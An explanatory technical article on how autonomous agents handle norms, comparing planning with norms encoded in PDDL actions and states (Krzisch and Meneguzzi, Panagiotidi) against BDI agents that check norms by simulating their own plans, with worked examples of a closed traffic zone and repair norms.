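# Planning with norms in the action and state model, compared with agents that check norms by simulating their own behaviour

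## What does it mean for an agent to plan or act under norms?

An autonomous agent, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or a driverless taxi, is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. When many agents share an environment with one another or with people, their designers want some control over how they behave. One way to get it, borrowed from human society, is to use norms. A norm is an obligation or prohibition that applies under stated conditions and that an agent can break, such as a speed limit or a rule that closes part of a city centre to cars between five and seven in the evening.

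An agent that respects norms needs a way to tell, before it acts, whether a course of action will break one. Two research traditions are relevant, automated planning and agent programming. In automated planning, a planner computes courses of action from a description of what each action does. In agent programming, a developer writes courses of action in advance, and the program chooses among them. The two traditions share many terms but sometimes use them differently.

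### States, actions and plans

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known initial state to a goal, when the effects of each action are certain and nothing else changes the world. A state describes the world at one moment by listing the facts that hold, such as that the agent is at S and that a road leads from S to Z1. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform the action, and an effect, which lists the facts that the action makes true or false. The preconditions and effects of all the actions make up the action model.

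Planners usually read the action model in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain, as Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, describe it, contains the predicates and the actions, while a PDDL problem adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. An action for travelling between two places is short:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
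  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are variables. Replacing them with S and Z1 gives one particular action, which is available only when the agent is at S and a road runs from S to Z1. After the action, the agent is at Z1 and no longer at S. Anything the effect doesn't mention stays the same.

A plan is a sequence of such filled-in actions, a₁ to aₙ. Its trajectory is the sequence of states s₀ to sₙ, where each state sᵢ after s₀ results from performing aᵢ in the previous state. The plan solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold in the state where the action is performed and the goal holds in sₙ. A classical goal concerns only the last state, so a planner that doesn't represent bus lanes will accept a plan in which a car reaches the station by driving in one.

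### The parts of a norm

Four conditions make up a norm in the framework of Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*. Each is a formula about the state of the world, just like the precondition of an action. One of her examples keeps drivers out of bus lanes:

| Condition | Function | In the bus-lane norm |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | brings the norm into force | the person is in the city and driving a vehicle |
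| Maintenance | must hold while the norm is in force | the vehicle is not on a bus lane |
| Discharge | ends the norm | the person has left the city or stopped driving |
| Repair | makes good a violation | the person has paid the fine |

A violation occurs when the norm is active, nothing has yet discharged it, and the maintenance condition fails. Panagiotidi writes the bus-lane rule as an obligation, though most drivers would call it a prohibition, because she follows standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) in treating a prohibition of something as an obligation to avoid it. Her framework leaves out permissions, since an agent may do anything that no norm forbids.

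The bus-lane norm is a template with variables for the person and the vehicle. Filling in the variables produces a norm instance, such as one for Maria in her car and another for Jack in his van. Each instance changes state separately. It starts out active, becomes violated if the maintenance condition fails, and becomes active again when the driver pays the fine. If Maria leaves the city without paying, her instance stays open until she pays. An optional time limit turns an unrepaired violation into a permanent failure. Panagiotidi counts the norm as fulfilled only if all its instances are fulfilled.

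Obligations that demand an act need more care. In Panagiotidi's example, the police must evacuate a site once an order comes. She makes evacuation of the site both the discharge condition and the maintenance condition. Taken literally, this puts the police in violation from the moment of the order until the last person is out, because the norm allows them no time to act.

A deadline removes the difficulty. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends the Normative Programming Language (NPL), in which an obligation names an agent, a state that the agent must bring about, and a deadline. If the state comes about before the deadline, the agent has fulfilled the obligation, and if the deadline comes first, it has not. NPL also has a "maintenance condition", but this is closer to what Panagiotidi calls a discharge condition, because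 when it becomes false the obligation lapses without a violation.

A violation usually leads to a sanction. Yan and colleagues define a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to violating or complying with a norm, so rewards count too. In their example, Alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state and is fined if she fails. A further norm then gives Bob two seconds to apply the fine, and he is removed from the system if he doesn't. A norm that comes into force because another has been violated is called a repair norm, and it is usually a duty to pay a fine. Planners can also treat a sanction as a number. Krzisch and Meneguzzi attach a penalty of 20 to violating a norm that requires driving on the left in England, in a setting where every action costs 1. An agent that only minimises total cost will therefore drive on the right when doing so saves more than 20 actions.

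### Norms that an agent can break, and norms that it cannot

In the literature, regimentation means making it impossible to violate a norm, and enforcement means leaving violations possible but penalising them. A railway can regiment its ticket rule by putting a locked gate in front of the platform, or enforce it by leaving the platform open and sending inspectors through the carriages. *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena*, a paper on norms in electronic institutions, starts from this distinction.

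For a planner, a fully regimented norm is hardly a norm, because it works as just another precondition. Boarding requires a ticket just as moving requires a road. The planner will never produce a plan that includes the forbidden act, and it needs no notion of violation to avoid it.

One reason not to regiment every norm is that a barrier can stop an agent from doing something but cannot make it do something, as Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) explain in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. An obligation to pay for goods is hard to regiment because only force would guarantee the payment, and an agent forced to pay is no longer autonomous. Barriers can also fail, since people do climb over ticket gates, and Andrighetto and colleagues observe that a specification which rules out illegal behaviour has no provision for dealing with it when it occurs.

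Another reason is that breaking a norm is sometimes sensible. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that speeds in a 50 km/h zone on a dry, empty road to arrive sooner. It expects to escape notice, or judges that the time saved is worth the fine. Another taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, and it can expect the authorities to waive the fine. A speed limiter built into the engine would prevent both taxis from speeding.

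The restrictions an agent places on itself are distinct from those its environment imposes. Yan and colleagues also apply the word regimentation to agents that filter out every forbidden action themselves, even where nothing in the environment would stop them. Such an agent treats norms as unbreakable, but this strictness is a design choice in its decision procedure, and a designer can relax it without changing the norms.

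### Choosing a plan and building one

Much of agent programming follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, defines an agent's beliefs as its information about the environment, other agents and itself. It defines desires, or goals, as states of affairs to achieve, and intentions as commitments to achieving particular goals. The developer supplies a plan library, the set of plans that serves as the agent's know-how.

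A plan in the library typically has three components, which *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) calls the trigger, the context and the body. When a new goal arrives, the agent collects the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the goal. It narrows these to the applicable plans, whose context is true according to its beliefs, and selects one. It then carries out the plan's body, a list of actions and subgoals, returning to the library to find a plan for each subgoal. In an example from *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), walking from one location to another is a reasonable plan if the distance between them is short.

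Library plans can be very small. In *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, Hübner, Yan and colleagues program an agent that crosses a grid. One of its plans for reaching the destination is to step south if that cell is free, then pursue the same goal again. The agent has a similar plan for each other direction and prefers whichever plan brings it nearest to the destination. Its route results from these successive choices and is not written in the program, so the developer cannot tell by reading the library which cells the agent will pass through.

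A planner, by contrast, has no recipes. It combines single actions into a sequence that perhaps nobody has thought of before. A 2025 survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, still distinguishes between systems that learn to construct plans from scratch and systems that learn to pick the best plan from an existing pool.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should plan from single actions or use a plan library, which limits it to what the library provides for. Krzisch and Meneguzzi regard this limit as a substantial loss of flexibility, and accept that planning from single actions takes more computation. Hübner and colleagues regard it as a safety boundary, because a developer can verify the plans at design time and the agent will not create new ones. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether the library helps or hinders the agent depends on whether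 its author foresaw enough of the situations the agent will meet.

The label "BDI" is also not enough to identify which approach an agent uses. Panagiotidi's agent follows a modified BDI cycle, but it calls a planner where other agents would consult a library. The important difference is where the candidate courses of action come from.

### Why the present state may not reveal a violation

Two trajectories can end in the same state, one with a violation and one without. Suppose police are at the door of a building with people inside. They are in breach of their duty to evacuate it if an order came an hour ago and the deadline has passed, but not if no order came, even though the people, the police and the door may be in exactly the same positions.

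Hübner and colleagues therefore track a normative state alongside the state of the environment. It records which norm instances are active, violated or discharged at a given moment. A function ρ takes the current normative state p and the new environment state s and returns the next normative state, ρ(p, s). Another function, v, returns true if a normative state contains a violation. In the evacuation case, the normative state changes from "no duty" to "duty active" when the order arrives, and then to "duty violated" when the deadline passes with people still inside. An observer thus has to follow a sequence of pairs, (s₁, p₁), (s₂, p₂) and so on.

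Some norms don't need this memory. The bus-lane norm is active exactly when someone is driving in the city, so a single state is enough to tell whether it is in force and whether the vehicle is in the wrong lane. Krzisch and Meneguzzi make a similar distinction between norms that a planner can check in one state, given the action the agent takes there, and norms that it must check along a path, such as "whenever this happens, that must follow".

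The need for memory also depends on what the modeller puts into the state. If an evacuation order leaves a lasting record among the facts, the present state shows that the duty is in force. The normative state is then, in effect, part of the ordinary state, which is useful to planners.

### Seven places and a clock

Hübner and colleagues test their agent on a grid with a limited traffic zone that closes to the agent after the tenth step. A smaller version of the scenario has seven places. The agent starts at S and has to reach G. One-way roads lead through the zone, from S to Z1 to Z2 to G, and around it, from S to D1 to D2 to D3 to G. A clock starts at 0 and advances by one each time the agent moves along a road or waits. In PDDL, this means adding the effect `(increase (clock) 1)` to the `move` action above and defining a `wait` action with only that effect.

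The only norm prohibits the agent from being in Z1 or Z2. Its activation condition is that the clock reads 2 or more, its maintenance condition is that the agent is in neither place, and nothing discharges it.

| Clock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | S | Z1 | Z2 | G | |
| Detour | S | D1 | D2 | D3 | G |
| Prohibition in force? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The short route takes three moves and the detour takes four. On the short route, the agent passes through Z1 lawfully at clock 1, then breaks the norm at Z2, where it arrives just as the prohibition comes into force. Compliance depends on time as well as place, so the agent would also break the norm if it waited in Z1 for one step. The clock is part of the state, so the state shows whether the norm is active. If the clock were replaced with a siren that sounds once and leaves no trace, only the normative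 state would show this.

An agent at S can deal with this norm in two ways. In planning with norms, the norm is part of the model from which the agent plans, and the agent takes account of violations while searching for a route from S to G. In anticipatory norm checking, the agent keeps the plans its developer wrote and simulates its own choices before it commits to the goal. If the simulation turns up a violation, the agent looks through its lower-ranked options for a compliant course. Hübner and colleagues claim that simulating the agent's preferred course has linear complexity, while planning typically has exponential complexity.

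## How can a norm be written into an action?

Hübner and colleagues describe planning with norms as adding the norms to the specifications of actions and states. Actions are the simpler case, because an action already has a precondition and, in many planners, a cost. A norm that forbids or requires an action in certain circumstances can change either of these without changing the planner.

### Conditional norms

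Krzisch and Meneguzzi define a conditional norm as a tuple n = ⟨μ, χ, ρ, C⟩. The modality μ is either obligation or prohibition. The context χ is a set of facts with no variables left in them, and the norm applies in every state s where all those facts hold, written s ⊨ χ. The last two parts are an action, ρ, and the penalty for a violation, C. An agent violates the norm in state s if s ⊨ χ and one of the following is true:

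- μ is prohibition and the agent performs ρ in s;
- μ is obligation and the agent does not perform ρ in s.

The context serves the same purpose as Panagiotidi's activation condition. Her discharge and repair conditions have no equivalent, because the test in each state does not depend on what happened earlier. Norms that persist over time need different treatment.

Krzisch and Meneguzzi's test scenario has a norm of this kind. Agents travel between locations, some of which have bars. An agent can enter a bar, get drunk, leave, and sleep until it is sober. The norm forbids driving while drunk, so its context is that the agent is drunk and its action is driving from one place to another.

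The closed zone in the seven-place example doesn't fit the format so easily. It prohibits being somewhere, while a conditional norm can only prohibit doing something, so the modeller has to look one step ahead. Since every action advances the clock by one, an agent that starts at S is in the zone at clock 2 or later only if, at clock 1 or later, it performed an action that left it there. Four actions can do that:

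| Prohibited action | Context |
|---|---|
| move from S to Z1 | clock reads 1 or more |
| move from Z1 to Z2 | clock reads 1 or more |
| wait | agent is at Z1, clock reads 1 or more |
| wait | agent is at Z2, clock reads 1 or more |

The move from Z2 to G is missing from the table because it takes the agent out of the zone. Without the two rows for waiting, the agent could enter Z1 lawfully at clock 1 and stay there indefinitely. On the short route, the agent leaves S at clock 0, when no prohibition applies. It breaks one norm by moving from Z1 to Z2 at clock 1, and its last move is lawful.

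This translation ties the norm to the current list of actions. If the modeller later adds a tow truck that can pull the agent into Z1, the table needs another row, whereas the original ban on being in the zone would have covered that case.

### Taking the forbidden action away

To make a planner obey a prohibition, the modeller can add the negation of its context to the precondition of the forbidden action. Driving then requires that the driver not be drunk. In the seven-place example, with a fact `zone` that marks Z1 and Z2, the two actions become:

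```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                     (or (not (zone ?to)) (< (clock) 1)))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (increase (clock) 1)))

(:action wait
  :parameters (?here)
  :precondition (and (at ?here)
                     (or (not (zone ?here)) (< (clock) 1)))
  :effect (increase (clock) 1))
```

The idea of writing norms into actions predates work on norm-aware planners. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, argued that social laws, such as a rule that robots keep to the right of a path, belong in the representation of actions. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, applied this to STRIPS, a basic planning formalism, by treating a social law as an edit to the planning problem. For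 instance, the law that everyone drives on the right removes every action of driving on the left.

A planner working from the edited model can still enter Z1 at clock 1. No action is available there, because the only road leads to Z2 and waiting is also forbidden, so the planner backtracks and returns the detour. The dead end is harmless during planning, but an agent that was actually in Z1 at that moment would have no available actions in its model, and so no guidance on how to get out with the least damage. If roadworks closed the detour, the planner would report that no plan exists, without indicating whether the obstacle was a missing road or a norm.

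Researchers in this field repeatedly worry about laws that rule out too many actions. Under the first traffic law that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider, every robot follows one fixed, snaking loop around an n × n grid. The robots never collide, but one may need on the order of n² steps to reach a neighbouring point. Karpas and colleagues give the example of a law that lets a car enter a junction only when the crossing road is free. The law prevents accidents but can leave two cars waiting for each other forever.

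They use a planner to search for the failure. They build a classical planning problem in which each agent has a plan that works when the agent acts alone, and the goal is to find an ordering of all the agents' actions that makes some action fail or leaves agents deadlocked. If this problem has no solution, the law is safe for agents that pursue their own goals and respect it.

### Charging for the forbidden action

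The modeller can also keep the forbidden action and raise its cost. One way is to split the action in two. The lawful version requires the context to be false and costs 1, and the violating version requires the context to be true and costs 1 + C. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total:

cost = number of actions + sum of penalties for violations

In the seven-place example, the short route has a total cost of 3 + C and the detour has a total cost of 4. The planner breaks the norm if C is below 1 and takes the detour if C is above 1. If C is exactly 1, the two routes tie. If roadworks closed the detour, the planner would return the short route however large C was, because the penalty adds to the plan's cost but doesn't rule out the violation.

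How often a penalty applies matters as much as its size. Suppose a drunk agent has to make k drives. Sleeping first takes one extra action, which adds 1 to the plan's total cost, and makes all the drives lawful. Driving drunk adds kC if the penalty applies at every violating step, but only C if it applies once for the whole journey. With C at 0.4 and three drives, the agent sleeps under the first rule and drives drunk under the second. Krzisch and Meneguzzi test for violations state by state, which suggests a penalty at every violating step. But they describe the total only as the cost of the actions plus the penalties of the violated norms, so they leave open whether a norm broken three times incurs three penalties.

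In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) penalise an agent at each time step in which a rule applies and the agent's action doesn't comply with it. They write the rules in a policy language and translate them into a logic program that does the planning. Every rule has a label, so the program can report which rules a plan breaks as well as the total penalty. Penalties can vary with the seriousness of the offence. In their traffic domain, exceeding a limit of 45 mph by 6 mph carries a penalty of one point, and exceeding it by 20 mph carries three.

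Their main example has a car with three possible plans, each of four moves. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan had a "risky" mode that looked only at the length of a plan and so treated all three as equally good. Under the published penalties they differ:

| Plan | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Through the crossing | fails to stop for pedestrians | 3, or 6 if a later light is red |
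| No-entry street, fast | enters the street, then drives at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone | 6 |
| No-entry street, slow | enters the street | 3 |

The penalties separate the fast and slow versions of the same route, as Tummala and Inclezan intended. Alarmingly, they also make failing to stop for people on a crossing when the light is green equal to entering a no-entry street. Tummala and Inclezan use the three-point scale only as an illustration, and later refine the penalties for the pedestrian and school-bus rules to prevent harm to people. But any scheme that adds all violations into a single total has the same problem. Unless the gaps between penalties are very large, avoiding enough minor violations will outweigh committing a serious one.

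### Obligations to act

An obligation excludes every other action in the states where it applies. Under Krzisch and Meneguzzi's rule about driving on the left, an agent in England that parks or goes to sleep therefore violates the norm as literally defined. A prohibition on driving on the right would be closer to the norm's purpose.

Suppose the detour has a checkpoint at D1, where drivers must report. If the norm's context is only that the driver is at D1, the obligation still applies after the driver reports, so the driver can never lawfully leave. The modeller has to add a fact such as `unreported` to the context and have the `report` action delete it. Even then, every action except `report` has to change. The precondition encoding must make each of these actions unavailable to an unreported driver at D1, and the penalty encoding must add a penalty to each.

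Two obligations that apply in the same state are harder to handle. If the driver must both report and show a permit at D1, but can do only one thing at a time, any choice breaks one of the norms. A planner restricted to lawful plans will find no way to G, although a human driver would simply do one and then the other. Under the penalty encoding, the planner can also do both in turn, which adds two actions to the plan and incurs the smaller of the two penalties.

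Tummala and Inclezan avoid the conflict by allowing compound actions, which are sets of elementary actions performed in the same step. A compound action complies if it includes every action that is obligatory in that state and none that the agent must refrain from. The driver can then report and show the permit in the same step, if the model allows both at once.

### Testing for violations inside Graphplan

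Krzisch and Meneguzzi leave the action model as it is and build the violation test into the planner. For conditional norms they modify Graphplan, which plans using a planning graph, where levels of facts alternate with levels of actions, starting from the facts of the initial state. Each action level contains the actions that might be possible by then, and the next level contains the facts they might produce. The graph also records which pairs of facts or actions exclude each other. Graphplan adds levels until all the goals appear without excluding one another, then searches backward from them (see the notebook *classical planning approaches*). If the search fails, it adds another level and tries again. The original algorithm drew attention partly because it finds shortest plans and stops on problems that have no solution, according to *Extending Planning Graphs to an ADL Subset* (Koehler,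 Nebel and colleagues, 1997).

The simplest modification lets Graphplan extract every solution at the current level and then discards those that break a norm. Krzisch and Meneguzzi call this version Naive Graphplan. Their better version tests for violations during the backward search. At each level it goes through these steps:

1. Choose an action to achieve each current goal.
2. Backtrack if any of the chosen actions exclude each other.
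3. Make the preconditions of the chosen actions the goals for the level before.
4. Test whether the chosen actions violate a norm, using the new goals as a partial description of the state.
5. If they do and the plan has to be compliant, backtrack at once. Otherwise continue with the new goals.

In the seven-place example, suppose the modeller writes the clock as a separate fact for each reading, and every action has the current reading as a precondition. With three levels of actions, the search works backward from G and chooses the move from Z2, which is lawful. Reaching Z2 by clock 2 requires the move from Z1 at clock 1. The new goals include that clock reading, so the test finds a violation and the search abandons the branch without working out how the agent got to Z1. No other three-step plan exists, so Graphplan adds a level. With four levels, the branch through Z2 fails again, because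 both moving there from Z1 and waiting there at clock 2 are prohibited. The branch through D3 leads back to S without a violation.

Pruning saves very little in this example, but the saving can grow quickly. Suppose the last step is forbidden and the agent could perform each of the ten earlier steps in two ways. The naive version builds 1,024 complete plans and rejects them one by one, while the pruning version rejects the last step once. Pruning saves much less when the first step is the forbidden one, because the search runs backward and reaches that step only after building the rest of the plan.

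The same algorithm can look for plans that break a norm. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest an agent might do this to learn the sanctions in an unfamiliar system. In this mode the algorithm can't prune early, because a plan with no violation so far may still acquire one, so it rejects a plan only on reaching the initial state. The printed pseudocode overwrites the record of violations at each level, so an implementation also has to keep the earlier result.

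A more serious weakness of backward search is that it works with only a partial description of each state. That description contains the facts that later steps need, which may not include the norm's context. Driving normally has no precondition about whether the driver is drunk, so when the search chooses a driving action, the description may not include that fact. Krzisch and Meneguzzi note that the new goals must include the facts in the norm's context, but their pseudocode collects only preconditions. An implementer could add "not drunk" as a goal whenever the search chooses a driving action, which amounts to the precondition encoding.

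Obligations raise a related problem because the pseudocode selects an action only if it achieves a goal. It would never select `report` at the checkpoint if no later step needed its effect. The precondition encoding handles this case better because it makes leaving D1 depend on having reported, so reporting becomes a goal like any other.

### Blocksworld and drink-driving

Krzisch and Meneguzzi compared four planners on increasingly complex problems with an increasing number of norms. Two were the naive and pruning versions of Graphplan, and the other two used a forward search from the initial state, which Krzisch and Meneguzzi designed mainly for norms on the whole plan. Forward 1 rebuilds the partial plan each time it checks for violations, while Forward 2 stores the information as it goes. In the tests with conditional norms, all four had to find compliant plans.

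The first domain was blocksworld, a standard planning benchmark about stacking blocks, with problems numbered up to about 100. Around problem 50, Naive Graphplan and both forward planners stopped returning solutions because they ran out of time or memory. The pruning version of Graphplan kept returning solutions, and its running time rose only on the largest problems. Since the two Graphplan versions differ mainly in when they test for violations, this is good evidence that pruning partial plans works better than filtering finished ones.

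In the drink-driving domain, with problems numbered up to about 1,000, the ranking was reversed, and the forward planners were faster than both versions of Graphplan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest that Blocksworld may suit Graphplan because more of its actions can happen in parallel, or that the drink-driving problems may have been easier. They didn't run an experiment to decide between these explanations, so the results don't support a general preference for either kind of search.

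Krzisch and Meneguzzi smoothed the plotted curves by fitting splines through a sample of 100 data points, so a reader can't recover individual running times or the exact problem at which a planner failed. They don't state the time limit. The problems grew harder as the number of norms rose, and the plots include no planner running without norms, so the experiment can't show how much of the running time the norms caused. They also didn't report a test of minimum-cost planning with conditional norms, so the trade-off between penalties and detours is worked out in theory but not supported by measurements.

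### Norms in partial-order planning

Partial-order planners start with only the initial situation and the goal, then repair flaws in the plan until it is executable. A flaw might be a precondition that no step achieves, or a step that could undo another step's work. The planner fixes the order of two steps only when a repair requires it.

A 2023 extension treats norm violations as additional flaws. Its code, published by tokyramarozaka in *mimosa-iriela-extension*, adds flaws for missing obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The norms belong to institutions, and an agent acquires them by playing a role in one. In the test problem, an agent who is both a village member and a farmer has to feed a family, and can move, cut, fish or get a licence. If the plan has the agent fishing without a licence where the village requires one, the planner can add a step to get the licence first or send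 the agent to fish elsewhere. If a ban is temporary, the planner can move the forbidden step before or after it.

An obligation is easier to satisfy here than under Krzisch and Meneguzzi's definition. The planner can place the required action anywhere after the situation that triggers it, so the driver at D1 could report and then show a permit without breaking either norm. The planner also handles violations differently. If it can't find a compliant plan, it ignores a norm from the institution the agent values least and tries again, dropping further norms until it finds a plan. It doesn't compare a fine with the length of a detour. The 2023 design was presented without experiments on the planner's performance.

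## How can a lasting norm be written into the state description?

Whether a conditional norm applies depends on the facts in a single state, so it can't by itself capture a duty that outlives the event that created it, such as a duty to evacuate a site after an officer gives the order once by radio. A planner can handle such a duty if the modeller adds the normative state to the ordinary state, so that "this norm is in force" becomes a fact like "the agent is at S". Panagiotidi developed an encoding of this kind with Javier Vázquez-Salceda and Frank Dignum, and chapter 5 of her thesis contains the fullest version. It uses standard PDDL, so an existing planner can run it without changes.

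Each norm keeps its activation, maintenance and discharge conditions, but its repair condition becomes a separate norm. A violation lasts only while the maintenance condition is false. A norm instance can also become active again after its discharge, whereas in Panagiotidi's earlier formulation it could be activated and discharged only once.

The norm no longer needs an explicit time limit, because the modeller can write a deadline into the maintenance condition. For the police who must evacuate a site, the maintenance condition could be that fewer than ten steps have passed since the order. They then violate the norm only if people are still inside at the tenth step.

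### Six predicates for each norm

The encoding gives every norm its own copy of six predicates:

| Predicate | True of a norm instance when |
|---|---|
| `active` | its activation condition holds now or it was active one state earlier, and its discharge condition doesn't hold now |
| `inactive` | it is not active |
| `viol` | it is active and its maintenance condition fails |
| `complied-with` | it is inactive or its maintenance condition holds |
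| `prev-active` | it was active one state earlier |
| `prev-viol` | it was in violation one state earlier |

If Aᵢ, Mᵢ and Dᵢ stand for the activation, maintenance and discharge conditions in state sᵢ, two rules determine everything else:

activeᵢ = (Aᵢ or activeᵢ₋₁) and not Dᵢ

violᵢ = activeᵢ and not Mᵢ

No norm instance counts as active before the initial state. If the activation and discharge conditions hold in the same state, discharge takes precedence. A violated instance is still active, so breaking a norm doesn't release the agent from it.

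These rules update the normative state, like the function ρ in Hübner and colleagues' work. Here `prev-active` and `prev-viol` store what the planner needs from the previous normative state, and the rules for `active` and `viol` compute the new one.

### Derived predicates and memory

PDDL evaluates the conditions inside an action's effect before the action takes place. If `move` had to set `viol` directly, the modeller would need to work out in advance which moves end inside the zone and at what time. In the previous section, that translation produced four prohibited actions.

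No action has to set a derived predicate, because the planner works out its value in each state from a rule. *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005) gives such rules a precise meaning. The planner starts with every derived predicate false and applies the rules until nothing new follows, so whatever it can't derive stays false. Panagiotidi makes `active`, `inactive`, `viol` and `complied-with` derived predicates because each depends on the facts that hold after the latest action.

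Two of the four predicates, `inactive` and `complied-with`, are just the negations of `active` and `viol`. The PDDL standard makes them necessary because it doesn't let one rule use the negation of a predicate that another rule derives. Many planning researchers allow the negation if an earlier round of rules has already settled the predicate's value. Grundke and Röger (2026), in *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic*, prove that the standard and relaxed versions can express the same things and give a translation that removes the negations, so the extra predicates are a matter of notation. The thesis attributes derived predicates to PDDL 2.1, but according to Grundke and Röger, that version dropped them and PDDL 2.2 brought them back.

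The remaining predicates, `prev-active` and `prev-viol`, can't be derived from the current state because they describe the state before it. They are stored as facts, and each action updates them with conditional effects. For example, an action makes `prev-active` true if the norm is active and false if it is inactive. PDDL evaluates these conditions in the state before the action, which was an obstacle for `viol` but gives the correct values here.

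Every action needs these effects, even actions unrelated to the norm. Suppose a siren sounds for one step and brings the ban on the zone into force. If `wait` lacked the conditional effects and the agent waited once after the siren, the ban would no longer be in force in the model. The rule for `active` would fail because the siren would be silent and `prev-active` would still be false.

### The closed zone in PDDL

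The zone norm in the seven-place example has no variables and no discharge condition, so its rules are short:

```
(:derived (active)
  (or (>= (clock) 2) (prev-active)))

(:derived (inactive)
  (and (< (clock) 2) (not (prev-active))))

(:derived (viol)
  (and (active) (or (at Z1) (at Z2))))

(:derived (complied-with)
  (or (inactive) (not (or (at Z1) (at Z2)))))

(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
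  :precondition (and (at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (increase (clock) 1)
               (when (active) (prev-active))
               (when (inactive) (not (prev-active)))
               (when (viol) (prev-viol))
               (when (complied-with) (not (prev-viol)))))
```

The `wait` action gets the same four `when` lines. The precondition of `move` no longer mentions the zone, so the agent can drive into it at any time. Along the short route, the predicates take these values:

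| Clock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | S | Z1 | Z2 | G |
| `active` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `viol` | no | no | yes | no |
| `prev-active` | no | no | no | yes |
| `prev-viol` | no | no | no | yes |

The violation appears at Z2 and disappears at G, where the agent has left the zone but the ban is still in force. The stored facts change one step later. In this example the clock alone shows that the ban is active, so `prev-active` adds no information. If the siren replaced the clock, only `prev-active` would keep the ban in force at clock 3.

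The norm is a condition on states, so it also covers actions the modeller adds later, such as the tow truck's. A new action needs only the standard `when` lines, which a program can generate.

The checkpoint at D1 also becomes easier to model. Suppose one norm requires the driver to report and another to show a permit. Each norm comes into force on arrival and ends when the driver has done what it requires. Its maintenance condition is that the driver hasn't left without doing so. The driver can report and then show the permit without breaking either norm. Under the conditional format, the two obligations conflicted because each required a different action immediately.

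### Repair norms

So far, a violation has no consequences for the plan. Panagiotidi supplies them through repair norms, whose activation condition refers to the violation of another norm. For the zone, a repair norm could require the agent to pay a fine:

- activation: `viol` is true and `prev-viol` is false;
- maintenance: always true;
- discharge: the agent has paid the fine.

The reference to `prev-viol` makes the repair norm start only when a violation begins. Without it, the same violation would restart the duty at every step, even after a payment. On the short route, the duty to pay comes into force at Z2. At G the violation is over, but the repair norm's own `prev-active` predicate keeps the duty in force until the agent pays.

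This also determines how often a penalty applies, which Krzisch and Meneguzzi leave open. One uninterrupted violation of one instance leads to one fine, however long it lasts, so an agent that stays in the zone for ten steps pays once. An agent that leaves, pays and comes back owes a second fine, but if it comes back before paying, one payment covers both violations. The number of fines also depends on the choice of variables. If the norm had a separate instance for each place, driving from Z1 to Z2 during the ban would violate two instances and could lead to two fines.

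The modeller also has to make the record of payment temporary. If `fine-paid` stayed true forever, a single payment would satisfy the discharge condition of the repair norm for every later violation. One solution is to have every action except `pay` delete `fine-paid`.

Panagiotidi's code for repair norms is longer than it needs to be. The rule for an inactive repair norm has to state that the original norm is not in violation, and PDDL doesn't allow her to write `(not (viol))` there. She therefore replaces `viol` with its definition, then replaces `active` inside that definition, and so on. For one delivery norm, the resulting rule takes up ten lines. But `complied-with` already means "not in violation", so a shorter rule is equivalent:

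```
(:derived (inactive-rep)
  (or (fine-paid)
      (and (or (complied-with) (prev-viol))
           (not (prev-active-rep)))))
```

A repair norm can have its own repair norm. For example, the driver might have to pay within five steps, pay a surcharge if they miss that deadline, and surrender the car if they don't pay the surcharge either. Panagiotidi requires the last norm in such a chain to have a maintenance condition that is always true, so that no state counts as violating it. Otherwise, an agent could break the last norm without further consequence, which would make the whole chain ineffective.

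An unbreakable norm with no deadline lets the agent postpone the payment for as long as the plan continues. The agent has to pay eventually only because the planner rejects any plan that ends with the duty outstanding. If the model contains no action for paying, every violation leads to a dead end, and the planner has to find a route that avoids the zone.

The planner weighs violations by their consequences. Suppose each action costs 1 and paying also costs the amount of the fine, C. The short route takes three moves and one payment, so it costs 4 + C, while the detour costs 4. The agent therefore takes the detour for any fine above zero. When the penalty was a number added to the forbidden move, the agent preferred the short route for any C below 1, because paying didn't take a separate action.

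In Panagiotidi's main example, a pizza courier minimises a weighted sum of time, fines and penalty points. Depending on the weights, the courier may obey the law and take longer, or risk fines to deliver faster. If two norms conflict, the planner breaks the one whose repair adds less to the sum.

All this assumes that every violation is certain to bring its repair norm into force immediately. Panagiotidi regards this as a main drawback, since speeding doesn't always lead to a fine. Her model can't represent the driverless taxi that speeds because it expects to escape notice. She suggests, as future work, letting a repair norm come into force with some probability.

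### A goal that leaves nothing pending

The strict version of Panagiotidi's planning problem asks for a plan whose final state meets two requirements:

1. The agent has achieved its goals.
2. Every instance of every norm, including the repair norms, is inactive.

In PDDL, the second requirement becomes part of the goal. For the zone and its fine, the goal is:

```
(:goal (and (at G) (inactive) (inactive-rep)))
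```

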